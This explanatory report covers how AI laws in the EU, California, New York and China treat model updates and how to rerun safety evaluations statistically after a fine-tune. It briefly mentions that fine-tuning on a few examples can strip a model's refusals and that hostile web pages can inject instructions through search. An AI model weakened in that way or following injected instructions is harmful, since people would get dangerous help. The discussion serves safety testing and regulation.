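A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment before its provider can sell it in the EU. The assessment checks that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A public chatbot doesn't normally need this assessment, but a tool that ranks job applicants does. The tool's provider can usually carry it out itself.

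Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that does at least one of two things:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It modifies the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

The trigger based on purpose is usually easier to apply. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives an example. A retailer buys a tool that ranks outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records of a kind the vendor never trained it on, and adds a feature that rates applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate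 these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified tool and be responsible for the new assessment.

The answer is less obvious if the retailer's only change is to use the tool for all its vacancies instead of just entry-level ones. The purpose is broader but still within recruitment, and CERRE finds no clear threshold for such cases.

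A new purpose can trigger these duties even if the technology stays the same. For example, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool by sending prompts to a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights.

### Whether a successful repair affects compliance

The other trigger is more of a problem for accuracy corrections. In the earlier example, a recruitment tool's accuracy falls from the declared 94% to 85%. If the provider brings the figure back up by retraining the tool, the retraining has "affected" compliance in the ordinary sense of the word, because the tool now complies and previously did not. On this reading, the AI Act would require the provider to correct the tool and then require a new assessment because the correction restored compliance.

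A narrower reading seems more sensible. The concept comes from general EU product law, which the Commission explains in a non-binding handbook called the *Blue Guide* (2022). Under the *Blue Guide*, a modified product counts as new if three conditions hold:

1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
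3. Someone makes the product available or, where applicable, puts it into service.

A repair that restores the old accuracy and adds no new risk doesn't meet the second condition. The *Blue Guide* also allows manufacturers to treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. However, the AI Act's definition doesn't mention increased risk, and CERRE describes it as neutral about the direction of the change.

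Even on the narrower reading, higher overall accuracy doesn't prove that the risk has stayed the same. Suppose the tool assesses 800 younger and 200 older applicants. Before retraining, it assessed 90% of each group correctly. Afterwards, it assesses 95% of the younger applicants and 80% of the older ones correctly. Its overall accuracy has risen to 92%, but the error rate for older applicants has doubled. A provider that looked only at the declared figure would miss a change that probably affects compliance.

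### Changes planned in advance

Providers can avoid a new assessment by planning for changes. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A tool that its provider retrains in occasional batches may not "continue to learn" in this sense, but the provider can probably rely on Article 3(23), which treats changes as a substantial modification only if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan them.

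For example, the provider of the recruitment tool could plan to retrain it every quarter on the latest twelve months of applications. The plan might require accuracy of at least 92% and a gap of no more than three percentage points between age groups. A retrained version within those limits would need no new conformity assessment, but one with 91% accuracy would fall outside the plan. Medical device regulators already approve plans of this kind.

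A provider can foresee having to correct false statements about people, even if it can't foresee that its model will invent a conviction for Anna Berg. It could therefore plan for small factual fine-tunes as a category and set limits on their size and side effects. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan saves work later, but a plan to "improve the model as necessary" would give an assessor nothing to check. The changes also have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

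### Which tests the provider must repeat

Under EU product law, a substantial modification makes a product legally new and requires a full new conformity assessment, but the manufacturer can reuse much of the old evidence. Under the *Blue Guide*, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect, and must update the technical documentation only where the change affects it.

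This rule is easier to apply to a machine with separate parts than to a language model. An engineer who replaces a machine's guard can explain why its electrical insulation is unaffected. A developer that fine-tunes a model can't point to weights that deal only with recruitment and others that deal only with refusals, so it may need a test to show that an aspect is unaffected. The developer could still reuse its instructions for human supervisors or its analysis of who might be harmed.

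A new conformity assessment also might not cover the safety evaluations that an accuracy fine-tune is most likely to invalidate. For example, a recruitment tool's assessment covers things like errors and bias in ranking applicants. The tool could remain compliant even if the underlying model had become more willing to help someone build a weapon.

### Retraining, a swapped model and a hospital score

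Three of CERRE's cases involve ordinary updates. In one, the retailer's personnel department regularly retrains the recruitment tool on the most recent twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. Although the retraining is regular, its effects aren't necessarily small. Whether it is a substantial modification depends on what the initial assessment anticipated and on how large a shift must be to affect compliance. The Act gives no figure for the size of that shift.

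In another case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. This is closer to requiring a new assessment, but here too the vendor may have planned for the change. If the tool calls the model through an alias, the tool could also change without any action by the vendor. Using a fixed snapshot would at least let the vendor decide when to make the change and test it beforehand.

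The last case shows how an update to one system can disrupt another that nobody has changed. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people.

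Suppose the old version gave an 80-year-old man a 12% risk of dying, and the new version correctly puts it at 8%. If System C sets tighter alarm limits for patients whose risk is above 10%, his limits are now looser, although his condition is the same. C's vendor validated those limits using the old scores, so C may now miss signs that he is deteriorating, and D may assign his bed to someone else.

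A's vendor declared the update in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The vendors of B, C and D have changed nothing, but the combined system may still have become more dangerous. According to CERRE, it is unresolved how the definition should apply here and which company should be responsible. Higher accuracy should not be treated as proof of safety, because other systems may have been adjusted to the old errors.

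### The missing guidelines

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification. None seem to have appeared by early December 2026, even in draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave providers' obligations to later guidelines. Providers can get little help from technical standards yet. As of October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

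CERRE recommends that the guidelines give concrete criteria and lists of changes that do and do not qualify. It would generally keep routine updates outside the regime so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Companies that update their products often would benefit from this recommendation, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or gave input to the paper's series. The paper's author takes sole responsibility for the recommendation.

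One possible model is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a very similar definition. Draft guidance on that law says to consider whether a software update creates new routes of attack or new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The European Commission has since issued guidance on the law (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). If the AI guidelines took a similar approach, connecting a system to web search might matter more than a small fine-tune, because search lets hostile web pages reach the model.

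### Why a provider might leave an old system alone

The AI Act's transitional rules give providers a reason not to improve older systems. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A recital treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. For recruitment tools, the cut-off is the postponed start date of 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendments clarified that the exemption applies if at least one unit of a system reached the market before the cut-off, so the provider can keep selling units of the same design.

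Suppose a vendor releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 and notices two years later that its accuracy is falling. The AI Act's accuracy requirement doesn't apply to the tool if the vendor leaves it unchanged. But if the vendor retrains it and the change counts as significant, the tool must meet all the high-risk requirements and go through its first conformity assessment. Continuing to sell the less accurate version may therefore be the vendor's cheapest option under the Act.

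Other pressures weaken this incentive. An applicant can still use the GDPR to have false information about her corrected, and customers may not want a tool that is getting worse. Systems intended for public authorities also have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't changed. But the vendor can't be sure how much retraining it can do before losing the exemption, which could discourage even small repairs.

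### Later training belongs to the same general-purpose model

A public chatbot like the one that invented Anna Berg's conviction is more likely to come under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

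The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model, so one model can include several sets of weights. Update B therefore creates a new version of the same model. Update C creates a new model if the developer starts with a new pre-training run, but probably doesn't if it continues training the old model on newer data.

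The broad definition also makes the transitional rules for general-purpose models less harmful. According to the European Commission, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that retrains such a model doesn't seem to lose the extra time, because the retrained version still counts as the same model. The provider therefore has less reason to avoid corrections than the vendor of an old recruitment tool.

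A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle, even when the law treats an updated model as the same model. The European Commission expects providers to take measures continuously, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions.

These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, sent providers its first formal requests three weeks later.

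### The one-third threshold for other companies

If another company modifies the model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

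A rough calculation shows how high this threshold is. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

One third of this is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a customer fine-tunes update B on 50 examples of 200 tokens each, with three passes through them. That is 30,000 tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly 200 million times less than the threshold. The customer would have to train on almost seven trillion tokens to reach it.

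The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect on safety. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. The European Commission accepts that computation is an imperfect measure of capability, and calls the threshold an indicative criterion that leaves room for judging each case. A high threshold also makes sense because a shop that adapts a chatbot to its product range shouldn't have to assess the risk of biological weapons. But it leaves a gap if the shop's fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals and nobody tests them.

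The original provider may have to fill part of that gap. The Commission may consider who controls the weights when deciding who has modified a model. So if a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, for example, the provider might be responsible for the modified version.

### Lighter tests and full assessments

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a provider should assess a model before release and keep that assessment up to date. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way.

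The code has two levels of testing. Signatories run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. They can define these points by time, amount of training, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model, and must justify their choices in a published or confidential safety framework. A developer could, for instance, run a short set of tests after every fine-tune. Poor results may require broader tests or a full assessment.

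A full assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each of them, using model evaluations and other evidence.
3. Decide whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The signatory must complete this process before it releases the model and explain in a Model Report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

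Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the Model Report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's explanation has been "materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies through further training, extra tools or more computation per answer. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately and offers the changed model to users, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing that model.

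The measure also applies to models that haven't changed. A serious incident, a better evaluation method, or new evidence that the old tests don't reflect real use can be a reason to update the report.

### Whether update B is a material change

Further training is only an example of how a material change can come about, so update B doesn't automatically require a full assessment. Training on a few dozen true statements about one woman seems unlikely to undermine the case that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon. But if that case depends on refusals, the developer has some reason to check them, because fine-tuning often weakens them. The sensible course under the code is to treat the fine-tune as a trigger point, run a short refusal test and assess the model further if the results are worse.

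A broad effort to reduce a model's false statements is harder to dismiss as immaterial. Samwald and colleagues list the tendency to "hallucinate" as a possible source of systemic risk, so a developer that substantially changed this tendency, even for the better, would be changing something the code specifically mentions. It would still have to ask whether the change had materially undermined its reasons for considering the model safe.

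The difference between the two levels of testing matters when a correction is urgent. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations in a full assessment. That is about as long as the one month the GDPR allows for answering Anna Berg. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part as well. A developer that expects update B to require a full assessment therefore has another reason to block the false statement first.

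The signatory need not duplicate parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so a change to the model need not make all earlier work useless. For example, the signatory could keep its scenarios for how terrorists might misuse the model but repeat the refusal tests. This is close to the *Blue Guide*'s rule on unaffected tests. However, the signatory decides what is still appropriate, at least until the AI Office asks for its reasons.

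### The six-month update

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They don't have to do so in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified.

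The first exception does not mention material changes. On a strict reading, a fine-tune too small to trigger an immediate assessment could still prevent a developer from using this exception, because the fine-tune would have changed the model's tendencies slightly. The developer would then do a full assessment of a series of small corrections within six months, reusing old work where it still fits. On a less strict reading, changes that nobody can measure would not count. The text doesn't make clear which reading is right.

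The second exception suits companies that replace their models quickly, but the more capable model still needs its own assessment before release.

### Versions that are similarly safe or safer

The code's third exception depends on comparing the model with a safe reference model. The reference model must normally have completed the full assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The provider must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The code treats each version separately in this comparison, so an earlier version of the same model can be the reference.

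Under Appendix 2, the new version may count as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider can disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
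3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A version that qualifies needs no outside evaluators and no six-month report, which saves considerable work for a developer that has fixed only a few facts.

The benchmark condition is poorly suited to update B because it seems designed mainly to detect dangerous new abilities, where a lower score is reassuring. A fine-tuned model could score no higher on questions about viruses than before, and so pass, but refuse far fewer requests for dangerous information. The third condition covers such a change in principle. A developer could argue that it knew of no difference because it hadn't tested refusals, but published studies have made it foreseeable that fine-tuning could weaken them. Samwald and colleagues also require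 a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty. A developer would therefore be unwise to claim this exception for a fine-tuned version on capability scores alone.

### Trial releases

Developers often try a new version on a small share of their users before releasing it to everyone. An assessment may already be due when that trial starts. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act allows such tests for high-risk systems, subject to registration, official oversight and participants' consent. CERRE finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models.

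If a developer gives update B to 1% of its chatbot's users without telling them, it would be hard to argue that the new version is still only in the laboratory. A private preview for a few customers who know they are testing is less clear. The cautious approach is to finish any required assessment before either kind of trial, even though the developer loses a chance to find problems while few people are affected.

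### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new "frontier model" or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

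SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, which must include how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore carry out identical fine-tunes, and only one might have to report. A developer has the most freedom when it writes the framework, because SB 53 then requires it to follow what it has published, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

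The duty is also mainly to disclose. SB 53 doesn't prescribe which evaluations a developer must rerun after a substantial modification, so a report could rely partly on earlier results if the framework allows it. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept presenting old refusal results as describing its updated model could therefore violate that prohibition, even if the update was too small to require a new report.

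New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. After passing it, the state amended it to follow California's law closely, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. The act therefore leaves much the same uncertainty about what counts as "substantially modified". It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and that office could eventually clarify the phrase.

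### China's rule on important updates

China's national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, calls on providers to organise another security assessment after important updates or upgrades to a model. The standard, which took effect in November 2025, is formally voluntary, but it shows providers what the authorities expect when they review a service.

The standard builds on a 2024 technical document that sets out what such an assessment involves. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the listed security risks, and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also tests the model on at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

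These tests suit update B fairly well. They could reveal weaker refusals or new refusals of harmless questions. But they focus largely on unlawful and otherwise unacceptable content, so a model could pass them and still have dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or autonomous action.

The standard doesn't define an "important" update. A new version trained on refreshed data probably qualifies, but a single fine-tune about one person probably doesn't. The question is likely to arise fairly often, because China's Interim Measures mention further training as a way to deal with unlawful content. A provider that retrains its model for this reason may have to reassess it.

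### The three updates under each regime

The table assumes that the developer is large enough, and its model capable enough, for each set of rules to apply. For the EU's high-risk rules, it also assumes that the model is part of a recruitment tool those rules cover.

| Rules | Update A: output block | Update B: small fine-tune | Update C: refreshed training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Probably no new assessment | No clear answer, unless the provider planned the change | Probably a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change |
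| EU, Code of Practice | Probably no full assessment | Lighter tests if it reaches a trigger point; no clear answer on a full assessment | Full assessment if it is a new model or a material change |
| California, SB 53 | Probably no new report | No clear answer in the law; depends on the developer's framework | New report if it is a new model; otherwise depends on the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably no new report | No clear answer in the law | New report if it is a new model; otherwise no clear answer |
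| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Probably no reassessment | No clear answer, but probably not "important" | Probably a reassessment |

These answers apply to one update at a time, so a developer that makes a hundred small fine-tunes could decide each time that the latest one was too minor to require a new assessment, and end up with a model quite different from the one it assessed. For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would create extra work. The Code of Practice already has something similar in its six-month update, but only for a signatory's most capable models. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, but this doesn't oblige them to retest a model that has changed gradually.

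## Choosing which tests to rerun and reading the difference

Under most of these laws, the developer judges whether a small fine-tune such as update B has changed the model enough to matter. The developer also has to choose which evaluations to repeat, and then work out whether a difference between the old and new scores is real. Weeks of expert testing would be too much for a few dozen new training examples, but a few spot checks could easily miss a weakened refusal.

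### Tracing a change to the tests it could affect

Engineers who maintain ordinary software list what an update changed and what each earlier test result depended on, then rerun the tests whose results depended on something that changed. A bank that changes how its app displays dates doesn't have to retest how it calculates interest, because the two functions use separate code.

The same approach works for the parts of an AI system outside the model. Suppose a developer has results from three evaluations of its chatbot.

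| Evaluation | System prompt | Search | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of dangerous viruses, tested on the bare model | Not involved | Not involved | Involved |
| Refusals in the chatbot, with search off | Involved | Not involved | Involved |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in web pages | Involved | Involved | Involved |

If the developer changes only the search function, it needs to rerun only the test with hidden instructions. If it rewrites the system prompt, it also needs to rerun the refusal test. The virus result remains valid in both cases.

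*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases, including past failures, whenever the model version, prompt templates, search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. The comparison flags newly broken requirements, such as weaker refusals or leaked private data, and ignores harmless changes in wording.

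The list of dependencies should also include easily forgotten items such as the reasoning setting, the sampling settings and the AI judge that scored the answers. Pu and colleagues add that developers should test an update in the configuration they will release, including its memory and tools.

### Why tracing works less well for weights

All three evaluations in the table depend on the weights, so a fine-tune puts them in doubt. After correcting a statement about Anna Berg, a developer might hope to narrow the list by subject and test mainly questions about people.

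Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether updating a model on one subject changes its answers on others. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on narrow tasks, such as answering medical questions or filing science news under business. Before training, they stated which questions each update should affect. They then compared the models' old and new answers to multiple-choice questions from eleven areas. The medical update to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights changed 22.1% of the answers to medical questions and 9.9% of the answers to all other questions. Because most of the questions were not medical, two thirds of the changed answers were outside the intended subject. Across the medical, legal and news updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were within the intended subject.

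Average scores hid most of the changes in individual answers. After the medical and legal updates to the two main models, accuracy on questions outside the subject of the update moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of the answers to those questions switched between right and wrong.

The subject of an update was almost no help in predicting which other answers would change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the subject scored between 0.42 and 0.58. For the medical and legal updates, predictions based on how close the old version had come to choosing a different answer scored much higher, at 0.86 to 0.91. A short trial run of the update usually predicted the changes about as well. If refusals behave the same way, a developer should start by rerunning the dangerous requests that the old version only narrowly refused.

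Usama and Qadir also tried 720 unsafe prompts. The medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of the decisions to refuse or comply, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% when they reran the unchanged model. This is a much smaller effect than Qi and colleagues found after training on helpful replies, perhaps because the medical training taught the model only to pick a letter.

### From a quick check to expert testing

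A change to the weights could affect any evaluation, so a developer can't safely drop whole subjects, but it can vary how thoroughly it tests. The lightest tier is an automated regression set that runs in hours after every fine-tune. For update B, it might include dangerous requests from every category of harm, past failures, and questions about Anna Berg, other people with her name, and unrelated people.

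*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool of this kind for programs that classify text. The tool stores the test set with a hash, a short code that would reveal any change to the set, and uses the same set for every version. In a pilot with four versions of a classifier, it made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Storing the weights at lower precision caused only one of the 16.

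Developers gradually tune their models to a fixed test set, so Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a fresh set as well.

A middle tier, taking days, could repeat the full automated evaluations, with long conversations, several languages, known jailbreaks and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In the top tier, virologists or security researchers spend weeks trying to get dangerous help out of the model, and outside evaluators may join them. Several things should move an update up a tier:

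- The quick set finds a worsening, or has too few prompts to rule one out.
- The training was much longer than for earlier corrections, or its material is close to a dangerous subject.
- The system has gained tools, search or more time to reason.
- The developer's safety argument relies on behaviour that the lower tier doesn't test.
- Many small updates have accumulated since the last full evaluation.

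Small increases in the failure rate can add up over several updates. If ten updates each raise it by 0.4 percentage points, each could pass a test that allows an increase of 0.5, but the final version's failure rate would be 4 points higher than the original's. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last fully evaluated one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

Published prices for a full safety evaluation are hard to find. The best guide to how long one takes may be the EU Code of Practice, which allows at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, say that complete re-evaluation is often impractical because of computing costs, delay or missing training data, but they give no figures.

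### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose the developer gives 2,000 dangerous requests to the old version and to update B, and counts a failure whenever a version helps. The old version fails 20 times and update B fails 32 times.

| | New version refuses | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version refuses** | 1,958 | 22 |
| **Old version fails** | 10 | 10 |

The failure rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.6%. Only the 32 prompts on which the versions disagree contribute to that rise, because the others had the same result both times:

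rise = (22 − 10) / 2,000 = 0.6 percentage points

The standard error, a measure of how much this figure would vary by chance from one sample of prompts to another, also depends mainly on the disagreements:

standard error = √(22 + 10 − (22 − 10)² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.28 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so here it runs from about 0.05 to 1.15 points. If the developer had used a different set of 2,000 prompts for each version and got the same totals, the interval would have run from about −0.10 to 1.30, which could not have ruled out an improvement. Pairing helps because a hard prompt is hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out.

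McNemar's test also uses only the disagreements. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes it as the way to compare two trained models on the same cases. If the update had made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5% of the time. The evidence that update B is worse is therefore fairly weak.

The result applies only to this set of weights. If the developer repeated the fine-tune with the same data but a different random starting point, it would have to rerun the tests on the new weights. One of Usama and Qadir's news updates changed 19.7% of the answers outside its subject in one training run and 8.6% in another.

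Pairing also saves human work. Balachandran (2026) proves in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that if a score depends only on a model's final decision, people need to check only the cases where the versions decide differently. Checking a sample of those cases took a median of 327 human labels, compared with 2,906 for cases chosen at random. In the worked example, an expert who needed five minutes per answer would spend over 300 hours on all 4,000 answers but about five hours on the 64 from the disputed prompts.

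This saving is harder to achieve for a chatbot. Balachandran's method does not cover open-ended text scored by a judge. The language models in the experiments only classified text and had at most 1.4 billion weights. Two answers that both count as failures may also differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

### Fixing the margin before the test

No test can prove that a change is exactly zero, so the developer has to decide how much worsening it will accept. It should base this equivalence margin on the consequences of the extra failures. If the chatbot receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day, a margin of 0.5 percentage points allows 50 more of them to succeed daily. That margin also allows the failure rate to rise by half, from the old 1.0% to 1.5%.

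An update passes only if its whole interval lies below the margin. Update B's interval reaches 1.15, so it fails with a margin of 0.5 or 1.0 but passes with one of 1.5. A developer that chose its margin after seeing the result could always find one that let the update pass.

The developer also has to choose the number of prompts with the margin in mind. Even if the 32 disagreements had split evenly, the interval would have reached 0.55, so 2,000 prompts were too few. At this rate of disagreement, the test would need about 5,000 prompts to give an update with no real effect an 80% chance of passing.

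A common mistake is to release an update because the test found no statistically significant harm. This rule is easier to pass with a small or noisy test, but weaker evidence should make a safety check harder to pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an update that lowers a score by 0.20 when the margin for acceptable loss is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The update would pass the "no detected harm" rule about 56% of the time, but would pass less than 0.1% of the time if the rule required evidence that the loss is within the margin.

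Margins suit common, fairly mild failures better than catastrophic ones. Abbas and colleagues set separate limits on severe harms, so that greater usefulness can't offset a higher risk of them. The release rule in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), written for a model with four billion weights, instead applies a single margin, allowing accuracy on each earlier test set to fall by up to five percentage points. That may be reasonable for arithmetic, but on refusals it would let update B fail six times as often as the old version. The rule also sensibly counts any unmeasured check as failed.

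### Measuring the noise

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the 32 disagreements would have appeared without any update. The developer can find out how many by running the old version twice and comparing the results. If the two runs disagreed on about 20 prompts, ten each way, most of the disagreements in the table would be noise, and only the imbalance between 22 and 10 would need explaining.

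Kaplan did this with 40 combinations of model and setting. On questions about seeking resources or autonomy, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan also found that the same model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers. A developer that tested the old version in March on one server and the new one in June on another could mistake this difference for an effect of the update.

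Even when a model always picks its most likely next word, its answers to the same prompt can vary, because servers process requests in batches and batch size slightly affects how the calculations are rounded. Usama and Qadir found that changing the batch size altered 0.7% and 0.95% of the multiple-choice answers of their two main models. In open-ended chat, where one different word can change everything after it, it altered the substance of 21.4% and 11.4% of the replies. A developer therefore can't treat every changed chat reply as an effect of the update, and should compare simpler outcomes such as whether the model refused.

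Kaplan found that the AI judge caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, and that the models' randomness caused most of the rest. Adding prompts would therefore reduce the noise more than improving the judge would. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.8 percentage points in the worked example. Detecting a change half that size with the same probability would take four times as many prompts.

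### Reworded prompts are not independent

Suppose the 2,000 prompts are 400 requests, each worded in five ways. A version that fails on one wording will often fail on the other four, so the set contains less information than 2,000 independent prompts would. In Kaplan's experiments, rewordings multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. In the worked example, a threefold increase would widen the interval to about −0.4 to 1.6, and the apparent worsening could easily be due to chance.

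To allow for this, Kaplan resamples whole questions. The developer would draw 400 requests at random from its 400, allowing repeats, keep all five wordings of each, and recalculate the rise. It would repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Published results often don't account for these sources of error. According to Kaplan, Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests was also too small to reliably detect changes of less than 11 to 23 percentage points, so a developer that reran a set of this size and found no change would learn very little about refusals.

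### Many tests and repeated attempts

If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One bad result among twenty is therefore a reason to rerun that test on fresh prompts before drawing conclusions.

A common remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, but this is dangerous when a developer releases any update that hasn't been shown to cause significant harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that slightly exceeded the allowed loss in one of 32 user groups. With 512 examples per group and the stricter standard, a rule that blocked only updates shown to cause significant harm approved this one in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence that the loss was within the allowed limit in every group approved it in 2.6%. This second rule needed no correction for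 the number of groups because one failure was enough to block release.

The safer rule rejects many good updates. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a small program that recognises handwritten digits, they had too little data to approve any update.

A harmful update is also more likely to pass if the developer makes several versions of update B and releases the first to pass, or adjusts a failed version and tests it again on the same prompts. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, choosing among 100 harmful candidates this way led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. After a failed test, the developer should normally use new prompts.

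Looking at results as they arrive and stopping as soon as they are good enough has a similar effect. In Usama and Qadir's simulation, checking an ordinary test after every five prompts raised the rate of wrongly approved updates from the intended 5% to 33%. Statistical methods designed for continuous monitoring avoid this.

### Failures too rare to appear

If a version fails none of 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, zero failures in *n* trials rules out only rates above roughly 3/*n*. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a chatbot that received 100,000 dangerous requests a month would help with about 100 of them.

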